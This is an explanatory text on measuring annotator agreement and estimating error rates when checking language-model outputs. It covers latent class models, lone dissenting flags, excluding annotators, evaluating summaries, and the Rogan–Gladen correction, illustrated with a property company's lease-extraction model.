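Two annotators and two labels leave five unknowns: the share of entries that are wrong, and each annotator's rates of catching errors and of flagging correct entries. The two-by-two table gives only three independent numbers, because its four counts must add up to the total, so many answers fit equally well. For example, the table fits exactly if A is always right and B caught 32 of 40 errors and flagged six correct entries. It also fits exactly if B is always right and A caught 32 of 38 errors and flagged eight correct entries.

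With three annotators, there are seven unknowns, and the eight counts supply seven independent numbers. *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* (Walter and Irwig, 1988) shows that three is also the minimum when there are more than two labels. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) points out that the three have to share enough items, so the common core described earlier suits the method. The method also requires assuming that annotators are usually right, since swapping "correct" and "wrong" throughout would fit the counts just as well.

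With three annotators, no information is left over to test whether their mistakes are unrelated. Four annotators supply 15 numbers for nine unknowns, which makes a test possible, though Walter and Irwig warn that it may not detect when mistakes are related.

Suppose the strict annotator, C, was right about every field and 70 entries were wrong. A then caught 36 of them and B caught 34, and both missed the same 31. If their misses had been unrelated, they would both have missed only about 17. This account fits the eight counts exactly as well as Dawid and Skene's solution, but it treats all 31 entries that only C flagged as wrong, while their solution gives each about a 1% chance of being wrong.

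Anchoring can lead A and B to approve the same wrong entries. The method will then count those entries as correct and C's flags on them as mistakes.

Walter and Irwig describe a real case with the same ambiguity. Three experienced readers examined the chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. Kappa, calculated from the published counts, was 0.59 between readers 1 and 3, but only 0.42 and 0.41 between reader 2 and each of them. By the method's estimates, reader 2 missed 36% of cases, against 24% and 25% for the others, and wrongly reported thickening in 3.5% of healthy men, against about 1%. The estimate of 36% has a standard error of 17 percentage points, so there is little evidence that reader 2 missed more cases. The evidence that he reported more false positives is stronger, if the readers' mistakes were unrelated.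 But Walter and Irwig note that readers 1 and 3 may have made the same mistakes, which would make reader 2 look less skilled than he was.

Newer methods relax some of these assumptions. GLAD, which *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes alongside Dawid and Skene's method, allows items to differ in difficulty. The probability of a correct verdict is

1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

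An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an ease of 1, but only 55% of the time when the ease is 0.1. A mistake on a hard item therefore counts less against the annotator. Other methods add terms for mistakes that annotators share, as *Latent Class Log-Linear Models for Estimating Diagnostic Test Accuracy* explains, but each extra term is another unknown, which requires more annotators or further assumptions.

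In simulations of medical tests, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* found that wrongly assuming the tests' mistakes were unrelated biased the results, but the results were still much better than those from treating one imperfect test as the truth. For three annotators verifying extracted data, latent class models seem most useful for choosing which fields to adjudicate, and they shouldn't be the only ground for calling an annotator inaccurate.

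### How often the minority is right

In *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026), a study of chatbot answers to medical questions, when only one annotator flagged an error, the flag was usually right. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers looked for factual errors in each section of the answers, as did OpenAI's GPT-5. Medical experts and fact-checkers then adjudicated the sections where the annotators disagreed with each other or with GPT-5.

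Medical experts judged 87% of individual annotators' flags correct, and fact-checkers judged 75% correct, but each annotator found only about a fifth of the errors. When several people checked the same section, they all flagged it in only six cases, so for nearly every correct flag, at least one colleague had not flagged the section. A majority vote would have discarded many of these correct flags.

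The adjudication was only partly blind. The adjudicators judged each section first, then read comments explaining the suspected errors and could change their verdicts. Cecil and Freedman acknowledge that a persuasive but mistaken comment could have influenced the adjudicators. When two medical experts judged the same section, they gave the same verdict 81% of the time, and pairs of fact-checkers did so 67% of the time. These figures make the 87% and 75% less certain, but the medical experts reported a major error in 35% of their judgements before they saw any comments.

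Judging a dissenter only against unanimous verdicts can make correct objections look wrong. In the same study, only 2% of GPT-5's flags counted as correct among sections on which all the human annotators agreed. The figure was 90% once the medical experts' decisions were included, because GPT-5 had mostly flagged errors that the annotators had overlooked.

In breast cancer screening, by contrast, most lone flags turn out to be wrong, and later diagnoses provide a check that doesn't depend on the radiologists' opinions. Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022), in *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, followed 487,118 women in Norway whose mammograms two radiologists had read independently. In 35,818 cases only one radiologist saw anything suspicious, and screening found cancer in 697 of them, or 2%. When both radiologists did, it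 found cancer in 16%.

Those 697 were still 23% of the cancers that the screening found. Many of the other lone flags were informative too. When the radiologists discussed a suspicious mammogram and dismissed it, which mostly happened after a lone flag, the woman's odds of a cancer diagnosis before her next screening were 2.4 times those of women whom both radiologists had cleared.

A flag from only one reader is stronger evidence when readers need stronger grounds to flag. The Norwegian figures include findings that a radiologist thought were probably benign, while *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* counts decisions to call a woman back for tests. Among 99,013 screenings, the second reader called back 612 women whom the first had cleared, and 82 of them (13%) had cancer.

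People who mark errors in text can also mark too many. For *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), researchers rechecked 108 passages that human annotators had marked, for example as containing a factual error, and judged only 45.3% of the annotations fully correct. A company's own lone flags may not resemble those in any of these studies, but it can adjudicate 30 of them in an hour to check.

### Retraining, rechecking, reweighting and excluding

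If C misread a rule, the company should explain it and give C some new fields to judge. C or someone else then has to recheck the earlier fields the rule applies to, including those that only C judged. If C is right, the company has to explain the rule to A and B and recheck their work instead. This case is easy to overlook because agreement between A and B doesn't look like a problem.

Reweighting suits annotators who are consistently strict or lenient, when enough people have judged each item. Passonneau and Carpenter collected up to 25 labels per sentence from 228 online workers, who chose the meaning of a word in context. They blocked five workers for very poor performance but kept those workers' labels in the analysis, because Dawid and Skene's method could allow for unreliable workers. For 42 of the 45 words, at least 80% of the resulting labels had an estimated probability above 99%,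 although trained annotators had often agreed poorly. Those probabilities depend on the assumption that workers' mistakes are unrelated.

Excluding an annotator makes sense when they have not done the task or still can't do it after retraining, but it is also the easiest response to misuse. Dropping C, the strict annotator, raises the team's average kappa from 0.61 to 0.78, even though A's and B's verdicts stay the same. If C was the only careful annotator, the company has discarded its best evidence to get the higher figure.

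Published exclusion rules show how hard it is to recognise careless work from an annotator's verdicts alone. *SessionIntentBench* (2025), a test of whether language models understand what online shoppers want, excluded annotators who overwhelmingly favoured one answer. The five whose counts it published had chosen their favourite of four options 65% to 72% of the time. That may have been suspicious for those questions, but annotator A calls 80% of lease fields correct, and the percentage alone doesn't show whether those verdicts are right. An annotator's answers have to be compared with other people's answers to the same items.

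Screening didn't guarantee good agreement either. In one of the benchmark's four tasks, three annotators decided each answer, and they split two to one on 9,170 of 14,000 questions. Pairs of annotators therefore agreed only 56% of the time, and Fleiss' kappa can't have been above 0.13.

*Knowing What You Cannot Explain* (2025), which asked people to rate explanations of a computer's predictions, excluded participants who failed more than one attention check or gave every explanation the same score. It also removed two who never flagged an incorrect relevance score. Removing annotators who flag nothing would be risky when the extraction model is good. M4FC found that 0.7% of the labels in its data were wrong. At that rate, about half of all random samples of 100 labels would contain no errors, and a perfect annotator would flag nothing in those samples.

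The study then dropped explanations whose scores varied too widely. As intended, people were reasonably consistent on the remaining data, but this selection would raise any agreement figure calculated afterwards, making it a poor measure of how well people agree on new explanations.

A defensible rule for excluding an annotator relies on evidence other than agreement with colleagues, such as missed planted errors, failed attention checks or impossibly short completion times. The company should write the rule down before seeing the verdicts and apply it to A and B as well as C. Its report should state how many annotators the company excluded and why, and give kappa with and without them.

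### Keeping disagreement as information

Some researchers object to treating disagreement as a fault to remove. In *Truth Is a Lie* (2015), Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty argued that the idea that every item has a single correct label is a myth, and that disagreement can reveal an unclear item or a poorly defined label. Barbara Plank made a related case in 2022 and proposed the term "human label variation" for differences that are not mistakes. James describes one way to preserve these differences, which is to store the distribution of labels, such as "two of three annotators flagged this", instead of a single verdict.

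The argument is strongest for subjective questions, such as whether a remark is offensive. A dataset creator interviewed for *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024) warned that majority voting can "squash or stifle diverse opinions" in such tasks. But people also make mistakes when they label offensive remarks, and *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) notes that anyone who keeps every label still has to distinguish errors from legitimate differences. A stored distribution doesn't separate the two, because if one of three annotators flagged a field, the cause could be an ambiguous clause or a wrong click.

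Most lease fields have one right answer, so the company will usually want a final verdict. But if a contract gives two incompatible notice periods, a majority verdict would hide a conflict that the company's lawyers need to know about. The company should mark such fields as ambiguous and keep every original verdict beside the adjudicated one. This takes almost no extra work, and it lets someone reconsider C's flags if a later check shows that A and B missed the same errors.

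## Judging summaries and other generated text

Suppose the property company asks the model to write a half-page summary of each lease for its building managers. Unlike a notice period, a summary has no single right answer. Two summaries could be equally good with hardly a sentence in common. If one is more accurate and the other clearer, two managers could prefer different ones without either being mistaken. When A and B disagree about a summary, one of them may have missed an error, or they may want different things from it, and kappa doesn't distinguish these cases.

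Text generation researchers often skip the reliability check. In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) reviewed 135 papers from 2008 to 2018 that included a human evaluation. Only 24 reported how well the annotators agreed, and most of the figures were too low by the usual conventions. Yang and colleagues found that human evaluation itself had become less common, falling from 51% of the 2020 papers they analysed to 43% of the 2025 papers.

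### Rating the whole text

The quickest method is to have annotators score each summary, for example from 1 to 5. Weighted kappa suits two annotators. For larger groups, a better fit is a version of Krippendorff's alpha that treats scores further apart as worse disagreements. For long scales, such as 0 to 100, the usual measure is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than from differences between annotators or noise.

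James lists six versions of the intraclass correlation, which can give very different values for the same scores. If annotator B always scores ten points below annotator A, a version that measures consistency is 1, while one that measures absolute agreement is lower. Some versions describe a single annotator's score and others the average of several. With five annotators, a value of 0.40 for one annotator becomes 5 × 0.40 / (1 + 4 × 0.40) = 0.77 for their average. A report should name the version used, which should match how the project will use the scores.

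A score for the whole text doesn't show where a fault is, or whether the annotator noticed it. Most collections of human-labelled summaries have a strict rule that one unsupported sentence makes the whole summary unfaithful to its source. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, tested whether annotators had followed it. They had five language models score every sentence in four such collections, then compared the human labels with each summary's lowest sentence score and with its average. The labels correlated better with the average for all five models in two collections and for three of the five in the other two, so annotators apparently accepted summaries that were mostly right.

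The models' mistakes could produce a similar pattern, because one false alarm can bring the lowest score to zero. Zhang and colleagues therefore had a person label 492 sentences, and found that the models' error rates were low enough for the comparison to be valid. In the collection with the most suspicious labels, all five models flagged at least one sentence in 40% of the summaries that people had labelled faithful. A person who reread 28 of the flagged sentences judged 22 unsupported. If those cases are typical, about three in ten of the summaries labelled faithful contained an error. Agreement on whole-text labels can't reveal this problem, because two annotators who both label a summary faithful despite one unsupported sentence count as agreeing.

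### Choosing between two texts

Annotators can instead read two summaries of the same lease and choose the better one. They don't have to agree on what a score of 4 means, so differences in strictness disappear. Cohen's or Fleiss' kappa still applies, but its value depends on how the project names the choices.

Kappa for pairwise preferences can depend on how the choices are labeled. Suppose A and B each prefer model X's summary to model Y's in 90% of pairs, and choose the same summary in 85% of pairs. With the labels "X" and "Y", chance agreement is 0.82 and kappa is 0.17. If the form puts X's summary on the left or right at random, in the same position for both annotators, and the same choices are labeled "left" and "right", chance agreement is 0.50 and kappa is 0.70. The lower value measures whether A and B prefer Y's summary in the same pairs. The higher value also counts their agreement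 that X's is usually better. A report should state which labels it used and give percent agreement too.

Forced choices also lower agreement when the texts are equally good. If annotators A and B agree on every pair with a real difference but must guess on the other 40%, they agree on 80% of pairs, and kappa for the labels "left" and "right" is 0.60. A "no difference" label avoids the guessing, though annotators may disagree about when to use it.

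When an annotator chooses between two texts, the choice doesn't show why they made it or whether either text is good enough to use. In *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of methods for splitting text into claims, annotators compared two lists of claims from the same text and chose the one that was more faithful and more useful for fact-checking. If one list is more faithful and the other more useful, two annotators can agree on both points and still choose differently.

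### Checking the text claim by claim

The third method is to split a text into claims and check each against the source. Each verdict is again "correct" or "wrong", so kappa and specific agreement apply. But if each annotator splits the text, they may not be judging the same items.

Suppose a summary contains this sentence: "The rent is £2,000 a month, reviewed every three years, and the tenant can leave with three months' notice." The lease has reviews every five years. A splits the sentence into three claims, about the rent, the reviews and the notice, and flags the one about reviews. B splits it into two, with the rent and reviews together, and flags that combined claim. Both have found the same error, but the sentence is 67% correct by A's count and 50% by B's. Only the claim about notice is on both lists, so F1 for the lists is 0.40. If the company calculates agreement on shared claims,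 it includes only the notice claim, which both annotators approved, and excludes the error they both found.

*DecMetrics* (2025) describes the same effect on factuality scores and adds that splitting a summary into claims can change its meaning. For example, the claim "The tenant can leave" may be true, but the summary included a condition that the split removed.

Annotators for *VISTA* (2025), a method for checking facts in conversations, started from claims that software had already extracted, and could add, edit or remove them. Their final lists had an average F1 of 0.86, and on average 75% of the distinct claims on two annotators' lists appeared on both. That is good agreement, but the shared starting point probably raised it, and the claims that only one annotator listed may well have been the difficult ones.

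Annotators can find the same number of claims in a sentence but disagree about their content. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction* (2026), annotators broke sentences from research papers into claims, each with a subject, an object and a relation. They found the same number of claims in 93% of shared sentences, but alpha was only 0.64 for subjects, 0.65 for objects and 0.46 for relations. For a sentence saying that one method "complements well" another, one annotator recorded the relation as "is suited for", another as "is comparable to" and a third as "other". Each of these claims would need different evidence to check.

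A project can avoid these differences by splitting the text into set pieces before anyone judges it. In their study of chatbot answers to medical questions, Cecil and Freedman split each answer at its line breaks, which gave about eight sections per answer. The annotators agreed well on whether a section contained any claim to check, with an alpha of 0.79, but much less on whether it contained an error. The table counts pairs of verdicts on the same section, and several of its figures were calculated from the published counts.

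| | First annotators | Medical experts | Fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both found an error | 313 | 90 | 118 |
| Neither found an error | 10,859 | 2 | 19 |
| Only one found an error | 2,045 | 22 | 66 |
| Percent agreement | 85% | 81% | 67% |
| Alpha | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Specific agreement on "error" | 23% | 89% | 78% |
| Specific agreement on "no error" | 91% | 15% | 37% |

The first annotators read whole answers, in which errors were rare. The experts and fact-checkers mostly saw sections that someone had already disputed, so for them "no error" was the rare verdict. In each group, the rare verdict had the lowest specific agreement. When one medical expert found no error in a section, the other agreed only 15% of the time, compared with the 11% expected by chance.

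Flags raised by only one annotator in this study were usually right, so differences in taste explain little of the first annotators' disagreement. Judging sections instead of whole answers barely changed agreement. When the same annotators rated each whole answer for accuracy on a three-point scale, alpha was 0.16, almost the same as for sections.

Claim checking also misses omissions. A lease summary can be entirely true but not mention that the landlord may end the lease next year. To catch omissions, annotators need a separate list of the facts that every summary must include. They also need another question about clarity, because a list of claims doesn't preserve the order or emphasis of the text.

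### Five experts and a drug-discovery assistant

In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), of AstraZeneca and Chalmers University of Technology, measured agreement separately for several aspects of quality. They studied ChatInvent, an assistant that uses chemistry software to design molecules and plan how to make them. Five experts in AI for chemistry scored its answers to 30 questions, five of which appeared twice. The sample favoured complicated questions, on which the team expected less agreement.

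The experts gave each answer one of three labels on each of four dimensions. They could always see the definitions, along with notes on what the answer should include.

| Dimension | What the experts judged | Fleiss' kappa | How they used the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | how much of the required information is there | 0.63 | not reported separately |
| Relevancy | whether the information there is pertinent | 0.12 to 0.27 | the majority never gave a negative verdict |
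| Structural Clarity | layout and readability, whatever the content | 0.12 to 0.27 | the majority never gave a negative verdict |
| Scope Adherence | whether the assistant kept to its job and used its abilities properly | lowest of the four | one expert marked 1 answer "below target", another 13 |

Completeness was the dimension most like extraction, because the experts could compare each answer with a list. They evidently read the definition of Scope Adherence differently. One expert marked one answer "below target" and another marked 13, so they must have disagreed on at least 12 of the 30 answers.

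Granqvist and colleagues attribute the low kappas on Relevancy and Structural Clarity largely to the rarity of negative verdicts. Specific agreement on the lower labels would show how often the experts marked the same answers as flawed.

The kappa for all four dimensions together was 0.54, although the average of the separate values is only about 0.3. Pooling raises kappa because some dimensions get better scores than others. Suppose two annotators each call 90% of answers clear and 10% complete, and their verdicts are unrelated. Kappa is 0 on each dimension. In the pooled verdicts, each annotator says "yes" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.50. Observed agreement is still 0.82, which gives a kappa of 0.64, even though the annotators agree only that answers are more often clear than complete.

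The repeated questions gave 20 pairs of scores per expert. The experts matched their own earlier scores 82% of the time, with an overall weighted kappa of 0.69, compared with 0.59 between experts. The gap is small, so much of the disagreement between experts probably came from individuals scoring inconsistently rather than from stable differences in taste. An expert who marks the same 13 answers "below target" on a second reading is applying a consistent rule. Five questions are too few to be sure how much each source contributed, and the balance may differ between dimensions.

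The experts' written reasons also show that people can see the same fault and judge it differently. A language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored the answers too. In four cases it gave less than full marks for completeness because a table lacked a column that the notes required. In two of the four, an expert had noted the missing column but still called the answer complete, apparently having decided that a chemist could manage without it.

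### The dispute over low agreement

Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2018) argued in *Rethinking the Agreement in Human Evaluation Tasks* that high agreement is not always desirable. They had spent several rounds improving instructions for judging comprehension questions about a paragraph of text. In the last round, seven annotators judged ten questions on four criteria. Agreement was still below 0.67 on every criterion and as low as 0.11 on one. When the annotators discussed their verdicts, the differences fell into five groups.

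| Source of disagreement | Example |
|---|---|
| Style and taste | some British annotators disliked "in what city" and wanted "in which city" |
| Background knowledge | a garbled question about Time Lords made sense only to people who knew *Doctor Who* |
| Personal assumptions | "Which team finished the regular season?" seemed meaningless to those who assumed that every team does |
| Inference | the paragraph gave the city where someone printed a book, and the question asked where it was published |
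| Attention to detail | the question named a "Palace of Four Windows", but the paragraph had "Palace of the Four Winds" |

A rule that accepts only "which city" would raise agreement. It would also penalize a system for writing ordinary American English, and the system's developers would then train it to avoid a normal phrase. Amidei and colleagues therefore want evaluators to set an upper limit for agreement as well as a lower one, and to suspect that a task is too constrained if agreement exceeds the upper limit.

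The argument is convincing for style but weaker for the other groups. An annotator who overlooks "Windows" has made a mistake. The instructions could settle whether "printed in Paris" answers a question about publication. The relevant background knowledge is that of the intended readers, so a project can choose annotators who resemble them. Much of the disagreement was also closer to fact than to taste. Of the 133 differences that Amidei and colleagues counted over 100 questions, 78 concerned whether the paragraph answered the question and 55 concerned the language.

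Godwin and Piwek (2016), in *Collecting Reliable Human Judgements on Machine-Generated Language*, treated low agreement on a similar task as a fault in the instructions. Paul Piwek is an author of both papers. In a 2010 competition between question-writing programs, judges with minimal guidelines reached alphas between 0.25 and 0.41 on five criteria. Godwin and Piwek had new judges score practice questions, discuss every difference of more than one point and rewrite the guidelines. The judges had 48 such differences in the first round, 17 in the second and 3 in the third. Some early differences had simple causes, such as using the scale the wrong way round. When the judges then scored the competition's questions independently, alpha rose from 0.25 to 0.81 for relevance and from 0.41 to 0.84 for grammar and fluency. Ambiguity improved least, from 0.33 to 0.69.

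This shows that three rounds of discussion can bring a small group into close agreement, even about fluency. But the judges had written the new guidelines themselves, and Godwin and Piwek call their result an upper bound until new judges have used the guidelines. Amidei and colleagues object that another group's discussions might lead to a different standard. Testing this would require giving the finished guidelines to people who had not taken part in the discussions.

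The design of the question affects agreement, as do the guidelines. *RankME* (2018) found that ratings were significantly more consistent when people judged texts relative to one another on a continuous scale than with traditional methods. Earlier researchers had tended to attribute the inconsistency to personal preferences. *We need to consider disagreement in evaluation* takes a position between these two views: often more than one answer is correct, but annotators also disagree when only one is.

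### Correlation as a second measure

Amidei and colleagues (2019) proposed reporting a correlation beside kappa, because a strict judge and a lenient one can rank texts in the same order without giving them the same scores. They used Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, which leaves out any pair of texts that either judge scored equally. Gamma is the share of the remaining pairs that the judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. In one dataset, three experts had scored 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52 and gamma was 0.98, because one expert was consistently more generous than the second, who was more generous than the third. Fleiss' kappa also counts a 3 and a 4 as complete disagreement, so a weighted measure would have narrowed the gap.

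Gamma ignores ties, so it tends to be high when there are few labels. With two labels it is (ad − bc) / (ad + bc), where a and d count the agreements and b and c the disagreements. The original lease check, with a kappa of 0.48, has a gamma of 0.88. R1 and R3, the experts with a kappa of 0.197 on nodes, have a gamma of 1 because R1 flagged every node that R3 did.

If the company wants to know which of two models writes better summaries, a high correlation is enough as long as every annotator scores both models' work, because a strict annotator then marks both models down. It isn't enough if managers will receive only summaries that score at least 4, or if annotators A and B score different summaries. Strictness then changes the outcome, so the company needs a measure that reflects it.

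### When a narrower question raises kappa

Suppose A and B judge 100 lease summaries twice. The first time, they judge whether a manager could safely act on each summary. Kappa is lower than the company hoped, so for the second round it replaces this broad question with one that leaves little room for interpretation. Managers later find that 30 of the summaries would have caused them to make a mistake.

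| | Could a manager safely act on it? | Does it state the notice period? |
|---|---|---|
| Both "yes" | 55 | 78 |
| Only A "yes" | 15 | 1 |
| Only B "yes" | 10 | 1 |
| Both "no" | 20 | 20 |
| Percent agreement | 75% | 98% |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.94 |
| Unsafe summaries to which A said "no" | 22 of 30 | 9 of 30 |

Kappa more than doubles, but A catches fewer than half as many of the unsafe summaries. The new question misses summaries that state the notice period but get it wrong, omit an exception or bury it under trivial details.

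*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) reports a similar gradient in agreement. Annotators looked for invented content in financial texts written by four language models, making 200 judgements at each of three levels. Kappa was 0.883 for amounts of money and 0.657 for a second level, where the hard cases required matching numbers to real financial documents. It was 0.451 for implicit claims, such as a statement that something "remained stable", and the annotators disagreed on 50 of those 200 judgements. Some of the decline may come from differences in how common each kind of invention was. A team that checked only amounts of money could report almost perfect agreement and still miss a false statement that profits had been stable.

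*Halluscoring 2026* (2026), a competition in detecting false statements by language models, gave its annotators a still more narrowly defined task. They compared answers with verified ones and counted an answer as a hallucination only if it presented an unsupported claim as fact. They counted a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty as an error instead. Kappa was between 0.94 and 0.98 for each of the 17 models tested. This is a reasonable way to study confident falsehoods, but measuring how often the models were wrong would require adding the errors to the hallucinations. Annotators who judge summaries also have no verified answer to compare them with.

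The company can keep both kinds of question. Annotators would check a short list of facts that every summary must get right, then answer the broad question and give a one-sentence reason. The company should calculate kappa separately for each question, and accept a lower value on the broad one if annotators mostly repeat their own answers when they see the same summary again. If annotators still answer "no" to the broad question for summaries that pass every item on the list, their reasons will show what the list is missing.

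## From verdicts to an error rate for the model

Before the property company relies on the model, it needs to know what share of the entries are wrong. The share that annotators flag is only a rough guide, because annotators miss some errors and flag some correct entries. Suppose the model fills in 1,000 lease fields and gets 100 wrong, and each annotator catches 70% of the wrong entries and mistakenly flags 2% of the correct ones. An annotator who checks every field will flag 70 wrong entries and 18 correct ones, so the observed error rate will be 8.8%, while the true rate is 10%.

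### Settling disagreements

A second annotator will disagree with the first on some fields. The two can settle these disagreements by discussion or pass them to a third person, and a team of three can take a majority vote. Cochrane, which sets standards for reviews of medical research, requires reviewers to choose the procedure in advance. Otherwise they could pick whichever one gave the result they preferred.

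The table shows how each method handles the 100 errors. In the middle columns, one annotator's misses are unrelated to another's. In the last two columns, every annotator catches the same 70 errors and misses the same 30. In all columns, one annotator's false flags are unrelated to another's.

| Method | Errors found, unrelated misses | Observed rate | Errors found, shared misses | Observed rate |
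|---|---|---|---|---|
| One annotator | 70 | 8.8% | 70 | 8.8% |
| Two annotators, every disagreement settled correctly | 91 | 9.1% | 70 | 7.0% |
| Majority vote of three | 78 | 7.9% | 70 | 7.1% |

Discussion or a third person can raise the number of errors found to 91, but only if every disputed field is decided correctly. If the third person is no better than the first two, the result matches a majority vote. The vote gives better verdicts than one annotator, but its observed rate is further from 10% because it removes nearly all the false flags and finds only eight more errors.

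None of these methods finds an error that every annotator missed, which is another reason to mix a random sample of approved fields in with the disputed fields the adjudicator reviews.

Discussion, unlike voting, lets someone who has noticed a detail show it to the others. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), three retina specialists separately graded images for eye damage caused by diabetes, and the researchers compared their majority grades with the grades after adjudication. Weighted kappa between the two sets was 0.91, but the majority vote missed 11.9% of the patients whose disease was moderate or worse according to the adjudicated grades. Discussion can also let the most senior or confident person win. Annotators can reduce that risk by writing down the clause that supports their verdict before they talk.

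*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) shows how shared errors can go undetected when two models replace two people. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each extracted 384 fields from eight papers on repeat knee surgery in young patients. Both models were wrong in 15 fields and only partly correct in another 28. A person who checked only the fields where the models gave different answers could have missed up to 43 flawed fields. Vivekanantha and colleagues report that at least one model was fully correct in 365 fields (95.1%), but the counts in their table add up to 339 (88.3%).

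Their human reference answers had better protection against shared errors. Two medical students extracted the data separately and resolved their differences. A surgical resident then checked the whole file, including the answers on which the students had agreed. But the resident could see the students' answers, so anchoring may have caused the resident to miss some mistakes.

A project can also bias the error rate by rechecking only the flags. If a senior colleague reviews the 88 flags and removes the 18 false ones, the observed rate falls from 8.8% to 7.0%. Every remaining flag is right, but the observed rate is further from the true error rate because the false flags had offset some of the missed errors. Researchers who evaluate medical tests use the term discrepant resolution for a similar practice, in which a further test is applied only where a new test and the reference disagree. The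 FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* has an appendix on the problems with this practice.

Whatever the method, the project should save every annotator's first verdict, because agreement still has to come from those.

### Correcting the observed rate

If the share of entries that are wrong is p, the observed rate has two parts:

observed rate = catch rate × p + false flag rate × (1 − p)

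In the example this is 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 0.088. Collecting the terms that contain p gives

observed rate = false flag rate + p × (catch rate − false flag rate)

and solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − false flag rate) / (catch rate − false flag rate)

For the leases, that is (0.088 − 0.02) / (0.70 − 0.02) = 0.068 / 0.68 = 0.10, the true rate.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Researchers now apply it to language models that judge other models' answers, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) explain. These papers usually call the catch rate sensitivity or the true positive rate. Specificity is 1 minus the false flag rate.

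The same two annotator rates can make a model look better or worse than it is:

| True error rate | Observed rate | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 74% |
| 2% | 3.4% | 58% |
| 6.25% | 6.25% | 30% |
| 10% | 8.8% | 20% |
| 30% | 22.4% | 6% |

When errors are rare, false flags account for most of the observed rate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) finds the same for posts that break a platform's rules. If a company replaces a model that gets 2% of fields wrong with one that gets 1% wrong, errors halve, but the observed rate falls by only a fifth.

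When the true error rate is 6.25%, the observed rate is exactly right, even though the annotator has missed about 19 errors in 1,000 fields and wrongly flagged about 19 correct entries. Mistakes also partly cancelled in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), where a judge model checked whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. It made 8 mistakes in one direction and 16 in the other, but the overall rate moved by only 4 percentage points. An accurate error rate therefore does not guarantee that the individual verdicts are safe to act on.

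### Measuring the catch rate and the false flag rate

The company can measure the catch rate with planted errors and the false flag rate with entries already known to be correct. It can also have an expert judge a random sample of fields, including approved ones, and compare the annotators' verdicts with the expert's. This sample represents the model's real mistakes better than planted errors do, but 300 random fields would contain only about 30 errors. Dawid and Skene's method can estimate both rates without known answers if three annotators check enough of the same fields and their mistakes are unrelated.

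The rates used for the correction must describe the same kind of verdict as the observed rate. In the example, a single annotator catches 70% of errors, while two annotators with perfect adjudication catch 91%. Using the 70% to correct adjudicated verdicts would overestimate the model's error rate.

Both rates are estimates, so the corrected figure is less certain than the observed one. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the combined uncertainty. In the terms used here, with p for the corrected rate, it is

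variance = [ observed × (1 − observed) / n + (1 − p)² × false flag rate × (1 − false flag rate) / m₀ + p² × catch rate × (1 − catch rate) / m₁ ] / (catch rate − false flag rate)²

where n is the number of fields checked, m₀ the number of known correct entries and m₁ the number of known errors.

If the annotators caught 42 of 60 planted errors and flagged 4 of 200 entries known to be correct, correcting for their mistakes raises the model's estimated error rate from 8.8% to 10%, with a 95% interval from about 6% to 14%. The interval for the uncorrected rate, 7.0% to 10.6%, is narrower only because it does not account for those mistakes.

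Uncertainty about the false flag rate adds more than twice as much to the variance as uncertainty about the catch rate, because most entries are correct. Lee and colleagues also derive an approximate rule for dividing the known answers between errors and correct entries. For these numbers, it gives about 37 errors for every 100 correct entries.

If an expert has time to settle 260 fields reliably, drawing those fields at random and counting the errors may be better. With a true rate of 10%, the margin would be about 3.6 percentage points, compared with 4 after correction. Lee and colleagues made the same comparison for seven language models acting as judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two chatbots' answers. For a fixed number of human labels, using the labels directly was more precise than using them to correct any of the seven judges. The correction is more useful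 when annotators make few mistakes, or when planted errors cost much less than expert time.

Another method is to adjudicate separate random samples of the flagged and the approved entries. In the example, 80% of flags are right and 3.3% of approved entries are wrong, which together give the same 10%. But these shares depend on the model's error rate. For a new model with 2% errors, only 42% of the flags would be right, even if the annotators worked as before. Lee and colleagues' simulations show that several alternatives to Rogan and Gladen's correction have this problem. The correction itself stays unbiased when the error rate changes, as long as the catch and false flag rates stay the same.

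### When the correction misleads

Catch rates often change, because some errors are much easier to see than others. If the company plants only obvious errors and measures a catch rate of 90%, the corrected rate is 0.068 / 0.88 = 7.7%, which is further from 10% than the uncorrected 8.8%.

Comparisons between models are especially vulnerable to a wrong catch rate. Suppose a second model also gets 10% of fields wrong, but its errors are more plausible and annotators catch only half of them. They flag 6.8% of its entries. Correcting this with the first model's catch rate of 70% gives 7.1%, so the second model appears about three points better, although the two are equally accurate.

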